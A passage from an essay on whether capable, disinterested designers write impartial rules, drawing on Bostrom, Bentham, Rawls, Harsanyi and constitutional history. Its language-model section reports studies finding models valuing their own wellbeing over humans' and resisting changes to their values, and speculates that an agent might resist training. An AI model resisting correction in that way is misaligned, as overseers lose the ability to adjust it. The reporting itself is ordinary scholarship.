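The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent has for its own sake. By intelligence, he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An extremely intelligent agent could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom argued that the thesis does not require Hume to be right, because even if moral beliefs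 always produced some motivation, stronger desires could override it.

The thesis needs only the premise that skill at planning does not by itself bring particular final goals. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes seeing what is worth doing will say that the sand counter lacks an important part of it. Bostrom could agree without giving up his claim, because he defines intelligence more narrowly. He and Parfit may therefore both be right, since Parfit's ideal reasoners have abilities that Bostrom's definition leaves out. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so we can't infer from it how often very able agents have strange or partial goals, or that they usually do. For a council choosing a designer, evidence that a candidate can predict floods and draft clauses is not yet evidence about what it wants.

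### Young's criticism of the impartial standpoint

The philosophers in this dispute mostly agree that an impartial standpoint would be good to have, but the American political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that nobody can occupy one and that the ideal itself does harm. To be impartial in the sense she criticised, a reasoner must set aside its own situation, feelings and attachments, and then judge everyone by the same principles. Young argued that people always reason about justice from some situation, and that they cannot understand what is at stake for others by setting aside everything particular. When members of a dominant group claim to have done so, they tend to present their own experience as universal. The ideal also helps to justify hierarchy, because if one official can take every point of view, there seems to be less need for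 the people affected to take part.

This description fits the designer from a region where everyone calls water that reaches the sea wasted. It can truthfully report that it has no stake in the valley and has treated every claimant alike. But it has also treated its home region's idea of "use" as common sense, and because it considers itself impartial, it has little reason to ask the people who fish. A more capable designer of this kind would measure the water reaching the sea more accurately but still count it as wasted.

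Seyla Benhabib, a political theorist who shares many of Young's concerns, defended impartiality in *Toward a Deliberative Model of Democratic Legitimacy* (1996). Young wanted groups in different social positions to take part in public decisions and to change one another's views in the process. Benhabib pointed out that Young needs some standard of fairness and impartiality to tell a real change of view from one made under pressure. Without such a standard, Young also couldn't explain what is wrong with a dominant group presenting its experience as everyone's.

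I think both can be right, because a standard may be useful for finding faults even when nobody meets it fully.

 

Young's argument is strongest against a designer that cites its own impartiality as a reason to let it work alone, and much weaker against a council that uses impartiality to test the designer's draft.

### Reasoning ability and one-sided thinking

Psychologists have tested one small part of the idea that more able people judge more impartially. They have studied myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce evidence and test hypotheses in a way that favours one's existing opinions. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed this research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

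In one of their experiments, some American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it. Another study covered 15 policy issues on which people's opinions followed their own habits or loyalties, and the more able group showed no less bias on any of them.

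Ability did help when researchers told people to set their beliefs aside. In logic problems, for example, more intelligent participants were better at accepting the premise that all things that are smoked are good for the health and working out what followed. Stanovich and colleagues explain that intelligence gives people the mental power to override a belief, but that they often don't use it unless something prompts them to. A council might therefore get a fairer code from an able designer by telling it exactly which opinions to ignore. That works only for opinions the council already knows about, and the designer that forgot the fish had an opinion nobody had noticed.

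The same research group reported in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* that framing and anchoring effects were also largely independent of intelligence when each participant saw only one version of a problem.

Some later researchers thought that ability could increase bias. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a table of figures that described either a skin cream trial or the effects of a gun ban. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately, but on the gun ban they divided more sharply along political lines than other participants did. This result has not held up well. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the United States. Their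 result is evidence against the idea that ability increases bias, but it doesn't support the idea that ability removes it.

These studies compare people within the ordinary human range, and many of the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. The results cannot show what would happen to someone with Firth's omniscience. Some apparent bias may also be reasonable, because someone with good earlier evidence should be suspicious of a surprising new result.

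### Coherence and even-handedness in language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a different comparison, because researchers can put the same questions to models of very different ability. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They then looked for scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

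P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better the scores predict the choices, the more coherent the preferences.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one among the council's three drafts. More capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this similarity, which resembles the convergence Parfit expected, comes from training on overlapping data. Agreement is good evidence of truth only when people reach it independently, so agreement among models that learned from much the same text is weak evidence.

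Coherent preferences can still be partial. The researchers calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They did not report whether larger models value people more equally. They also found that more capable models were less attracted to coercive power but less willing to have their own values changed.

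The exchange rates have drawn the most criticism. When critics reworded the questions, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities, and one of the study's authors said that the rates came much closer to equality when models reasoned before answering. This gives the hope some support, since more thought seems to have produced more even-handed answers. It could also mean that reasoning makes a model more likely to give the answer its training rewarded.

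Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models the same kinds of choice either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions in the school essay, two in the video script and none in the other settings. Its rankings also changed the most of the five models, while the smallest model's changed the least, so greater ability did not bring steadier values in this small group.

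Researchers also disagree about averaging. When some models have no clear preference, they tend to pick whichever option carries a certain label, such as "A". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over both orders of presentation. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that averaging can create a ranking that wasn't there. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of questions for each model. Only 36 of the 60 sets of answers fitted a single ranking even loosely, and reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. After averaging, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same tidy ranking, which matched none of the individual sets.

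In one case, reversing the order of the options almost reversed a model's ranking. A model that always picked the first option would produce such a reversal, so this case fits the indifference explanation. It also suggests that the model had no underlying ranking on those questions that averaging could reveal. However, Wasson and colleagues ran the models without step-by-step reasoning, and they note that models allowed to elaborate can reach different conclusions.

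Survey methods have similar problems. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with human survey data and reports that advanced models have a settled core of values that does not reflect human diversity. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in survey-based tests of models' cultural values, which often lack checks on whether the results come from the model or from the test's design.

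In an experiment that bears on Bostrom's thesis, Mazeika and colleagues also trained a small model further on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, while penalising changes in how it processed other text. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So at this level of ability, training can change a model's stated preferences substantially without making it much more or less capable. Someone with worse intentions could presumably use the same method with a less fair-minded target. Parfit could reply that a small language model is far from his ideal conditions, and that an agent that fully understood the arguments might resist such training or correct its effects.

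## Removing the designer's personal stake

If ability doesn't reliably make a designer impartial, the people it will govern can still try to make sure that it has nothing to gain from the rules it writes. Lawyers call this kind of measure a conflict-of-interest rule. It doesn't depend on the designer's character, because even a selfish person can't favour their own farm in the valley if they don't have one.

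### Lawgivers who left

The simplest method is for the designer to leave. In his *Life of Lycurgus*, the Greek biographer Plutarch says that Lycurgus made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he came back from the oracle at Delphi, and then starved himself to death so that he would never return. Historians doubt that Lycurgus existed, but Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens around 594 BC, certainly did. According to the historian Herodotus, the Athenians swore to live under Solon's laws for ten years, and he spent those years abroad so that nobody could make him repeal any of the laws.

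Solon's departure kept him from ruling under his own laws, but it came too late to stop his friends from profiting. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, reports that Solon told some acquaintances about his plan to cancel debts before he announced it. They borrowed money, bought land, and became rich when the debts were cancelled. The *Constitution* rejects the rumour that Solon shared the profit, and Plutarch adds that Solon lost money he had lent to others. So the reform may have cost Solon money and still enriched people around him. A designer that gives up its own stake in the rules may likewise have associates who keep theirs.

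Some countries have limited framers' personal stake by barring them from the offices they create. In May 1791 the National Constituent Assembly, which was writing France's first constitution, accepted Maximilien Robespierre's proposal to bar its members from the next legislature. After that, no deputy could hope to gain from making a seat there more powerful or better paid. But the deputies also had less reason to care whether the new legislature worked, and it lost the experience of everyone who had spent two years on the constitution. War and the king's attempt to flee contributed much more than the ban did to the fall of the monarchy in August 1792, ten months after the new legislature met. The ban also didn't keep the framers out of politics. Robespierre kept his influence through the Jacobin Club and in 1792 won a seat in the National Convention, which the ban didn't cover.

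Two centuries later, Thailand similarly barred the drafters of its 1997 constitution from running for office for a period. Electoral corruption revived anyway, as Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) report in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, and a coup ended the constitution in 2006 without much public resistance. This is weak evidence against the ban, because a ban on drafters doesn't restrict the politicians who later work under the constitution.

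### Whether framers serve themselves

These bans are justified only if framers would otherwise write rules for their own benefit. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, sorted framers' motives into reason, which he defined as disinterested principle; passion; and interest, which he defined as the welfare of the drafters or of the groups and institutions they belong to. He concluded that framers' personal interests matter less than those of their constituents, though he also found that institutional interests dominated constitution-making in Eastern Europe after communism. A legislator with an institutional interest wants legislatures to be powerful, whoever sits in them. Elster therefore proposed that specially convened assemblies, not ordinary legislatures, should write constitutions, and that legislators should have no central role in ratifying them.

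Ginsburg and colleagues tested part of this. They had information on who took part in making 460 of the 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005, and classified these 460 by the body that did most to shape the text. They then scored each text on how many of 21 possible powers it gives the legislature, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

| Main body in the process | Constitutions | Average score |
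|---|---|---|
| Assembly elected only to write the constitution | 103 | 0.38 |
| Assembly elected to write it, which then became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive | 84 | 0.30 |
| Other | 20 | 0.20 |

If legislators favoured their own institution, constitutions written by ordinary legislatures should give the legislature more power than those written by special assemblies. They gave it slightly less, and the difference was not statistically significant. Constitutions made mainly by executives gave legislatures significantly less power than those written by special assemblies, about 6 of the 21 items compared with about 8. Both results held after allowing for changes over time.

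They call this "rather strong exculpatory evidence" for legislatures, because countries that already favour strong legislatures are probably more likely to let a legislature write the constitution. That should have raised the legislatures' scores even without self-dealing, and it didn't. But they also mention that members of a special assembly may expect to win seats in the next legislature, which would give both groups much the same interest. The assemblies that turned themselves into legislatures had the highest average, which fits this suspicion, though 26 cases are too few to put much weight on. The index also covers only the formal powers of legislatures, so it would miss, for example, a tax exemption that a framer wrote for landowners.

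The evidence against executives is easier to believe, partly because some cases are so blatant. In Nigeria, the Armed Forces Ruling Council kept the final edit of a new constitution for itself. The Constituent Assembly had drafted a provision to make taking part in a coup a punishable offence, and the officers struck it out, calling it tautological.

The most studied case of suspected personal gain is the 1787 Philadelphia convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The historian Charles Beard argued in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913) that many delegates stood to profit from what they wrote. For example, a number of them held government securities, which would rise in value if a stronger national government could pay its debts. Forrest McDonald challenged this account in *We the People* (1958) by examining each delegate's property. Elbridge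 Gerry of Massachusetts doesn't fit Beard's account well, since he held a large amount of government securities but refused to sign the Constitution.

One delegate's votes can't show whether self-interest affected them, because a person may have conflicting interests as well as principles. From 1986, the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt used statistical models to separate these influences, estimating how the chance of a yes vote changed with a delegate's own property and his state's economy. Ginsburg and colleagues say the results give some support to the view that economic self-interest affected the votes, both at the convention and in the state conventions that ratified the draft.

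The main weakness in the data is that the convention recorded votes by state, not by delegate, so researchers have to infer many individual votes from speeches, letters and the size of the majority within a delegation. Jac Heckelman and Keith Dougherty re-examined the voting evidence in 2007, and scholars still disagree about how much the delegates' own property mattered, as opposed to their constituents' interests. The two influences are hard to separate because a planter from a state full of planters would vote the same way under either one.

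A more capable designer may also be better at serving its own interests than the record of human framers suggests. Elster collected cases in which framers misjudged what would benefit them. In 1919, for instance, Germany's Weimar Assembly adopted proportional voting, although this went against the interests of the socialist government. Researchers who look for self-interest in the finished text will miss framers who tried to benefit themselves and failed, and a designer with better foresight would fail less often.

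### Bentham's unpaid foreigner

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to remove the designer's personal stake before drafting began. In manuscripts from 1821 headed *Codification Offer*, he argued that the best person to draft a nation's code of laws was a foreigner working alone and without pay. He hoped to do this job himself and offered his services to any nation.

He wanted one draftsman because a group can hide its members' misconduct. *Codification Offer* calls a board a "folding-screen". Each member can say "Not in me but in those others is the fault", and outsiders can seldom prove otherwise. Each added member makes them all less answerable to public opinion. He also wanted the draftsman to hold no share of political power. The legislature would revise the draft and enact the parts it approved.

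Bentham argued against paying the draftsman because whoever pays becomes a patron, and a draftsman who hopes to be chosen will study what the patron wants. He thought this temptation would do harm even if the draftsman resisted it, since nobody could be sure that he had, and suspicion would lower the esteem that the code needed. Bentham showed he was serious by returning a present from Emperor Alexander of Russia.

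The timing of payment causes further trouble. If the nation pays in advance, it may never get the code. Payment on completion rewards haste. A salary for as long as the work lasts is a "bounty upon delay", and the draftsman may never finish if finishing would leave him worse off. Bentham admitted that a sensible mixture of these methods could remove much of the objection to timing, though not the objection to patronage.

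Leaving the work unpaid also biases who does it, a problem he noticed but discussed only briefly. He expected unpaid work to attract everyone with a real taste for legislation except those who could not support themselves while doing it. In the valley, that might exclude most of the townspeople but none of the large farmers. The job could then go to the people with the most to gain from the code itself, even though the rule against pay was meant to keep the designer from gaining.

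Bentham's case for a foreign drafter is more about prejudice than interest. He argued that even an unpaid native with no patron has local prejudices, which go unchecked because his readers share them and don't notice them. A foreigner's prejudices stand out because his readers have different ones, and both their prejudices and their reason act as a check on his. Bentham concluded that if two drafts are otherwise equally good, the foreigner's has "the fairest title to acceptance".

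The argument for a foreign designer is clever because it doesn't require the foreigner to be wiser or fairer than a local. Suppose everyone in a valley assumes that the oldest farms deserve the most water. A local designer will write that into the rules, and no one will object. A designer from a region of new towns may write the opposite, and the farmers will notice right away. They can then argue about a question nobody in the valley had thought to ask.

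The check fails when the foreigner and the natives have the same blind spot. A designer that thinks of water reaching the sea as wasted would meet no resistance in a valley where people think so too, and the fish would still get too little water. The check also does less than Bentham hoped when the foreigner is much cleverer than the readers. He assumed that readers would recognize a foreign prejudice as foreign, but a designer that understood the valley's opinions well could express its own preferences in terms the farmers already used.

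Natives also differ from one another more than the argument allows. Townspeople may notice a farmer's prejudices. In a manuscript of November 1821 headed *Codification Proposal*, Bentham himself described how lawyers' interests differ from everyone else's, since lawyers and judges benefit when the law leaves judges more discretion. A public that recognizes its lawyers' self-interest can check at least some native draftsmen.

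He also saw the danger of giving one person the sole right to propose laws. In another sheet of the *Codification Offer*, he wrote in 1822 that such a person can reduce the power of those who vote on the laws to nothing. He proposed letting anyone submit a draft. Each code would have one author, so that readers knew whom to blame, but the legislature could choose among several codes. This protects against agenda control better than a single disinterested drafter would, since an option that one author leaves out may appear in another's draft.

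Bentham had ruled out payment and could expect no power in Greece or Guatemala, but like Rousseau's legislator, he could still gain glory. *Globalizing Jeremy Bentham* (Armitage, 2011) quotes an 1831 note in which he called himself "the most ambitious of the ambitious" and imagined an empire over the whole human race for all future time. He also had a complete theory of what laws were for, the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and meant every clause to serve it. A nation that accepted his offer would have received an honest draft for free, but it would have enacted Bentham's conception of the good.

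### Foreign drafters and local conditions

Bentham could recommend foreigners partly because he thought much the same laws would be right everywhere. Armitage traces this view to *A Fragment on Government* (1776), where Bentham wrote that existing laws differ widely between countries, while the law that ought to be is "in all countries to a great degree the same". But Montesquieu had argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* that laws should fit a people's climate, work, religion and customs so closely that it would be a great coincidence if one nation's laws suited another. If he was right, a foreigner's ignorance may do more harm than a native's prejudice. Bentham conceded a little of this, doubting that any foreigner could complete a code in all its details.

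Constitutions written under military occupation are an imperfect test. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2008), in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, identified 107 occupations of independent states since 1816. They found 42 new constitutions, 30 written during an occupation and 12 within three years of its end. Of the 107 occupations, 81 produced none.

To see whether occupiers copied their own institutions, the researchers compared which of 92 possible rights each constitution included. Their similarity score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for a perfect match. The average for all pairs of constitutions in force at the same time was −0.35. For the 33 occupation constitutions that they could pair with the occupier's own, it was −0.28, a modest difference of about half a standard deviation. Among the 191 constitutions in force, the American one ranked 176th in similarity to the Iraqi constitution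 of 2005, which American officials helped to write.

The foreigners can write their values into a constitution and still get a low score, because they may prefer something other than what they have at home, as happened in Japan. In early 1946 the Japanese government had a draft constitution by Joji Matsumoto, a professor of commercial law with close ties to the country's industrial conglomerates. It kept the emperor sovereign and changed little. The draft leaked to the press and caused an outcry, and General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American occupation, used the opportunity to give his own staff a week to write a replacement.

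Some of these Americans admired Roosevelt's New Deal, and they drafted an article saying that all land in Japan should ultimately belong to the state. The United States had no such rule, and the drafters would not have gained any land from it. They also proposed a parliament with one chamber, unlike their own Congress. Japanese officials rejected the land article and obtained a second chamber, so they did notice the foreigners' ideals and remove some of them, much as Bentham had predicted. But Japanese readers had already protested against the draft by Matsumoto, who was Japanese himself, and Bentham thought people would not check a draftsman from their own country.

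The officials had much less freedom than Bentham wanted readers to have. MacArthur's staff told them that the American draft would form the core of the new constitution and they would have to justify any departure from it. They resisted partly through the translation. Matsumoto changed the text, citing style, removed the preamble, and dropped parliament's role in passing the law that governed the imperial household. The Japanese version also limited rights to Japanese nationals, while the original had covered everyone. Letting local officials revise a foreign designer's draft can therefore remove protections as well as the designer's prejudices.

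By Elkins and colleagues' measure, Japan's postwar constitution was closer to its 1889 constitution than to any of the other 62 they compared it with, and the American one came sixth. Japan had never amended the postwar constitution as of 2008. The researchers think it survived partly because Japanese politicians were divided. Conservatives wanted to change the clause renouncing war but never had the two-thirds of parliament they needed, and the socialists who defended that clause could not abolish the monarchy.

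Constitutions written under occupation last about 13 years on average, compared with 17 for all constitutions, and half of the few that outlive the occupation are gone within two years. But Ginsburg and colleagues report that the difference in lifespan disappears when they control for other factors, so the shorter average may not support Montesquieu. Occupied countries have usually just lost a war, which is hard on any constitution.

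Occupiers are also foreigners with a large stake. After the Spanish-American War, the United States had Cuba's 1902 constitution give it the right to intervene if democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions then refused to compromise, because each hoped to bring the Americans in on its own side. Bentham's foreigner would have had no army and no interests to protect. We can therefore learn something from occupations about unfamiliarity with local conditions, but very little about what a disinterested outsider would write.

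### Drafters chosen by lot

Selection by lot gives the job of designing rules to people who know the place but have no career in its politics. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia used it to decide whether to replace its voting system, in which every elected politician has a stake. The Citizens' Assembly had one man and one woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts, two Indigenous members and an appointed chair. Officials drew the names at random, but only from people who had said they were willing to serve, and politicians were ineligible.

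The members received 150 dollars for each day of work, which Bentham would have called a reward for delay, but a fixed deadline at the end of the year kept them from prolonging the work. After months of classes, public hearings and discussion, they voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation in which voters rank candidates. The largest parties would probably have lost seats under this system, so it is hard to imagine their legislators proposing it.

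The politicians also kept control of the assembly's scope and the threshold for adoption. The government limited the assembly to the question of how votes turn into seats, and required its proposal to win 60% in a referendum. The proposal won 57.7% in 2005 and failed. It won only 39% in a second referendum in 2009, so public support was not very firm. Still, the first result illustrates why Elster wanted to keep legislators out of ratification as well as drafting.

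Choosing members by lottery makes their interests roughly those of the public, if the people who volunteer are typical. The members still had a personal stake, because each was a voter who would live under the new system. The lottery also doesn't change their opinions about the purpose of an election. The members agreed to judge voting systems by how proportional the results were, how well local areas were represented and how much choice voters had. Someone who values a strong single-party government would have chosen different tests, even with no more to gain than the members had.

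### How people with no stake divide money

Experiments can remove a designer's personal stake much more completely than any constitution has. Economists call someone who decides how others are treated but has no stake in the result a spectator. If people divided goods differently only because of self-interest, spectators facing the same facts should agree.

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) had Americans and Norwegians make such decisions in identical conditions. About a thousand adults in each country took part as spectators. Each considered two workers, strangers recruited through an online labour market, who had done the same kind of task. One worker stood to receive 6 dollars and the other nothing, and the spectator could leave this as it was or move money from the first worker to the second.

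The researchers varied the reason for the difference and the cost of reducing it. Some spectators learned that a lottery had decided who got the 6 dollars, and others learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. In a third group, a lottery had also decided who got the money, but each dollar given to the poorer worker cost the richer one 2 dollars. A spectator in this group who wanted equality had to leave each worker with 2 dollars, so the pair lost a third of the money.

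Americans left more inequality in place than Norwegians did. In both countries, people accepted more inequality when it came from productivity than when it came from luck, and the cost of redistributing money made little difference. The researchers sorted the answers into three principles. Egalitarians divide the money equally, whatever caused the difference. Libertarians don't redistribute, even after a lottery. Meritocrats equalise differences caused by luck but let the more productive worker keep more. Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at roughly 40%, but there were more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway.

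In *Fairness Across the World* (2022), the same researchers and Erik Sørensen extended the design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Spectators again generally cared more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it, but the amount of inequality they accepted varied widely between countries.

These are small decisions about small sums, and the people making them did not have to live with the result or hear from the worker who lost. People might think harder about a water code. But more thought would not obviously make an egalitarian and a libertarian agree, since neither is mistaken about the facts. Suppose three designers who own no fields in the valley are writing its water code. One farm has water left in August because its owner built a better reservoir, and another because a storm filled its pond. A meritocratic designer would let the first farm keep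 its water and share out the second's, an egalitarian would share out both, and a libertarian would share out neither.

When the council chooses a disinterested designer, it is therefore also partly choosing a principle, even if it doesn't mean to. The valley can expect a more equal division if Bentham's foreigner comes from Norway than if he comes from the United States, though a single Norwegian may well be a libertarian. Drawing many drafters by lot from the valley would at least produce the valley's own mixture of principles, but the drafters would still have to settle on one rule.

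### What impartiality costs

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule questioned whether removing the designer's stake is always worthwhile. He argued that constitutions often break the legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause, that they do so for good reasons, and that impartiality is one benefit to weigh against others.

Sometimes nobody impartial is available. If legislators can't set their own pay, for example, the president might, but presidents have their own reasons to reward or punish a legislature. A foreign drafter has the same problem, because somebody with a stake in the outcome will choose the foreigner. Bentham saw this problem with pay but said less about who would choose among competing codes.

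Excluding people with a personal stake can also remove those who know most or will work hardest, and it can weaken an institution's independence. The United States Constitution makes each house of Congress the judge of its own members' elections. This invites abuse by the majority party, but if the president's officials decided who had won, they could threaten any legislator who opposed them.

A designer with no personal stake may also lack local knowledge. Suppose the valley's main canal leaks 10 of the river's 100 units into the ground, and only the people who farm beside it know. A foreign designer takes nothing for itself but never hears of the leak, so everyone shares 90 units. A local farm owner writes one clause that gets the canal repaired and another that quietly gives her own farm 3 extra units. The others then share 97 units, and they are better off with her than with the foreign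 designer as long as she takes less than 10.

So the value of excluding the designer depends on how much it could take and how much it knows that others don't. A more capable designer raises both, since it might find leaks that no farmer had suspected but also take 20 units through clauses that nobody else understood. The council can roughly imagine the farm owner's tricks, so it could sensibly make Vermeule's comparison there, but it would have to guess for a designer whose gains it could not detect. In that case, a firm exclusion looks better than in most of his examples. If the council needs what an interested designer knows, it can keep that designer and use a veil rule, which leaves decision-makers uncertain who will gain from their decision.

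## Choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), James Harrington described two girls who have to share a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The girl who cuts knows she will get the piece the other leaves, so however greedy she is, she does best by cutting the cake in half.

A veil of ignorance applies a similar idea to the rules of a whole society. People choose the rules without knowing which position they will occupy under them. Suppose the owner of the oldest farm has to write the valley's water code before she finds out whether she will live there as a farmer, a townsperson or someone who fishes the river. She still wants as much as she can get. But a clause that gives the oldest farms the first claim could leave her taps dry if she ends up in the town, so she has to consider how the code affects people in all three positions.

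### What the choosers know

The American philosopher John Rawls named the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined a group of people, the parties, who must agree on principles for their society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its system of property. He called their situation the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the parties don't know their own class, wealth, race, gender, talents or intelligence. They also don't know how rich their society is or anything about its history. They do know the general findings of economics, psychology and other sciences, and that resources are moderately scarce.

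Rawls argued that the parties have a basis for choosing even though they know so little about themselves, because some things are useful in almost any way of life. He called these things primary goods, and they include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Each party tries to secure a good share of these goods, without envying the other parties or trying to help them. In later work Rawls compared the parties to trustees, who must do the best they can for the people they represent.

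Rawls could have made the parties benevolent instead of self-interested, but then he would have had to say how benevolent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear answer to whether they should care half as much about other people's good as about their own, or one-fifth as much. Behind the veil, self-interest leads each party to consider every position, so Rawls doesn't need such a figure. The veil therefore requires much less of people than Rousseau's approach, in which the legislator had to work for the happiness of others even though its own happiness didn't depend on them.

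Rawls thought the social contract of the English philosopher John Locke showed what happens without a veil. In Locke's theory, people know their gender and how much they own, so those with property can hold out for better terms. The others might then rationally agree to a constitution under which only men with property can vote, because they would still benefit from having a government.

Rawls's veil also hides the parties' own religion, philosophy and conception of the good, which conflict-of-interest rules leave in place. The designer that reserved 40 units of water for wildlife would have to choose without knowing whether it loves wild rivers or thinks rivers exist to be used. If it made the reservation, it might turn out to be an irrigator bound by an ideal it doesn't share. Rawls thought the parties would insist on equal freedom of conscience for much the same reason, since none would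 risk belonging to a faith that the law suppressed.

No real designer can forget what the veil hides, but Rawls said that people can enter the original position at any time by reasoning only from what the parties in it would know.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi had worked out a different version in two papers in the 1950s. His chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires, and is ignorant only of which person it will be. It reasons as if it had an equal chance of being anyone.

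Suppose a society has n people, and uᵢ is the utility of person i under a certain rule, meaning how well the rule satisfies that person's desires. The chooser's expected utility is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

which is also the average utility of the whole society. So a chooser that maximises its own expected utility will rank rules as a utilitarian would, by the average, even if it cares about nobody but itself. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, draws the lesson that hiding people's identities doesn't by itself give priority to the worst off.

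The equal chance gives each person's interests the same weight. It isn't a forecast of who the chooser will be. Suppose the valley's forty farms have 200 residents and the town has 20,000. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these people has about a 1% chance of living on a farm. If the chooser instead assumed that living on a farm and living in town were equally likely, each farm resident would count a hundred times as much as each townsperson.

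Rawls objected that Harsanyi's chooser knows too much. The chooser takes people's desires as given and tries to satisfy them, including those that unjust institutions have produced. If a majority has learned from segregation to despise a minority, for example, the chooser will count that prejudice among the desires to satisfy. In Rawls's version, the parties choosing the rules don't know anyone's desires, so that they can judge the institutions that shape those desires. Harsanyi later replied that malicious preferences should not count, but then somebody has to decide which preferences are malicious.

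### Rawls's maximin

Rawls also stipulated that his parties don't know the odds of landing in each position or how many people occupy it, so he thought they had no good reason to treat the positions as equally likely. He argued that they should use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, as people would if an enemy were going to assign them their place.

The girl cutting the cake is in roughly that situation, because the other girl is sure to leave her the smaller piece. The parties have no such enemy, so Rawls needed other reasons for them to focus on the worst position, and he gave three. They have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin would secure, and the alternatives might leave them in conditions they could hardly accept. The agreement is also permanent, so a party that gambles and loses can't try again.

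Harsanyi thought maximin was a poor way to make decisions. In a reply published in 1975, he imagined someone in New York who has to choose between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying, and the plane might crash. Someone following maximin would stay in New York, however small the risk. Rawls accepted that maximin is unsuitable for most choices under uncertainty and defended it only for the special conditions of the original position.

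They therefore disagreed mainly about whether those conditions are special enough. Harsanyi could give terrible outcomes very low utility, so that a cautious person weighs them heavily without ignoring everything else. Under maximin, only the worst-off person's income counts, so a society that gives three people 11, 12 and 13 units of income is better than one that gives them 10, 50 and 90. Rawls expected such extreme trade-offs to be rare in practice, because raising the prospects of the worst off usually affects the people above them too.

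*Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes Rawls's conclusion to pessimism, ambiguity aversion and risk aversion. Pessimists expect the bad outcome, people averse to ambiguity dislike not knowing the odds, and people averse to risk dislike variation in outcomes even when they know the odds. The paper treats these attitudes as cognitive biases, but Rawls would dispute that. Someone who can choose only once and has to live with the result may have good reason to be wary of unknown odds.

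### Two societies

A small example shows how much the choice depends on attitude to risk. Society X gives three people incomes of 10, 50 and 90, and society Y gives them 30, 40 and 50. A person must choose between X and Y without knowing which of the three incomes will be hers.

If she goes by average income, she picks X, which averages 50 against 40 for Y. If she uses maximin, she picks Y, because its lowest income is 30 and the lowest in X is 10. But she might also use equal odds and still care about risk. One way to describe this is to say that her utility rises more slowly than her income, for example as its square root. Society X then gives her an expected utility of

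(√10 + √50 + √90) / 3 ≈ 6.57

A guaranteed income of 43.2 would give her the same utility as her chances in X, because the square root of 43.2 is about 6.57. The table gives this guaranteed equivalent for each society, except in the maximin row, which gives the lowest income.

| How she chooses | Society X | Society Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 50.0 | 40.0 | X |
| Equal odds, square-root utility | 43.2 | 39.6 | X |
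| Equal odds, logarithmic utility | 35.6 | 39.1 | Y |
| Maximin | 10.0 | 30.0 | Y |

These four methods are points on one scale. Economists often write the utility of an income x as

u(x) = x^(1−c) / (1−c)

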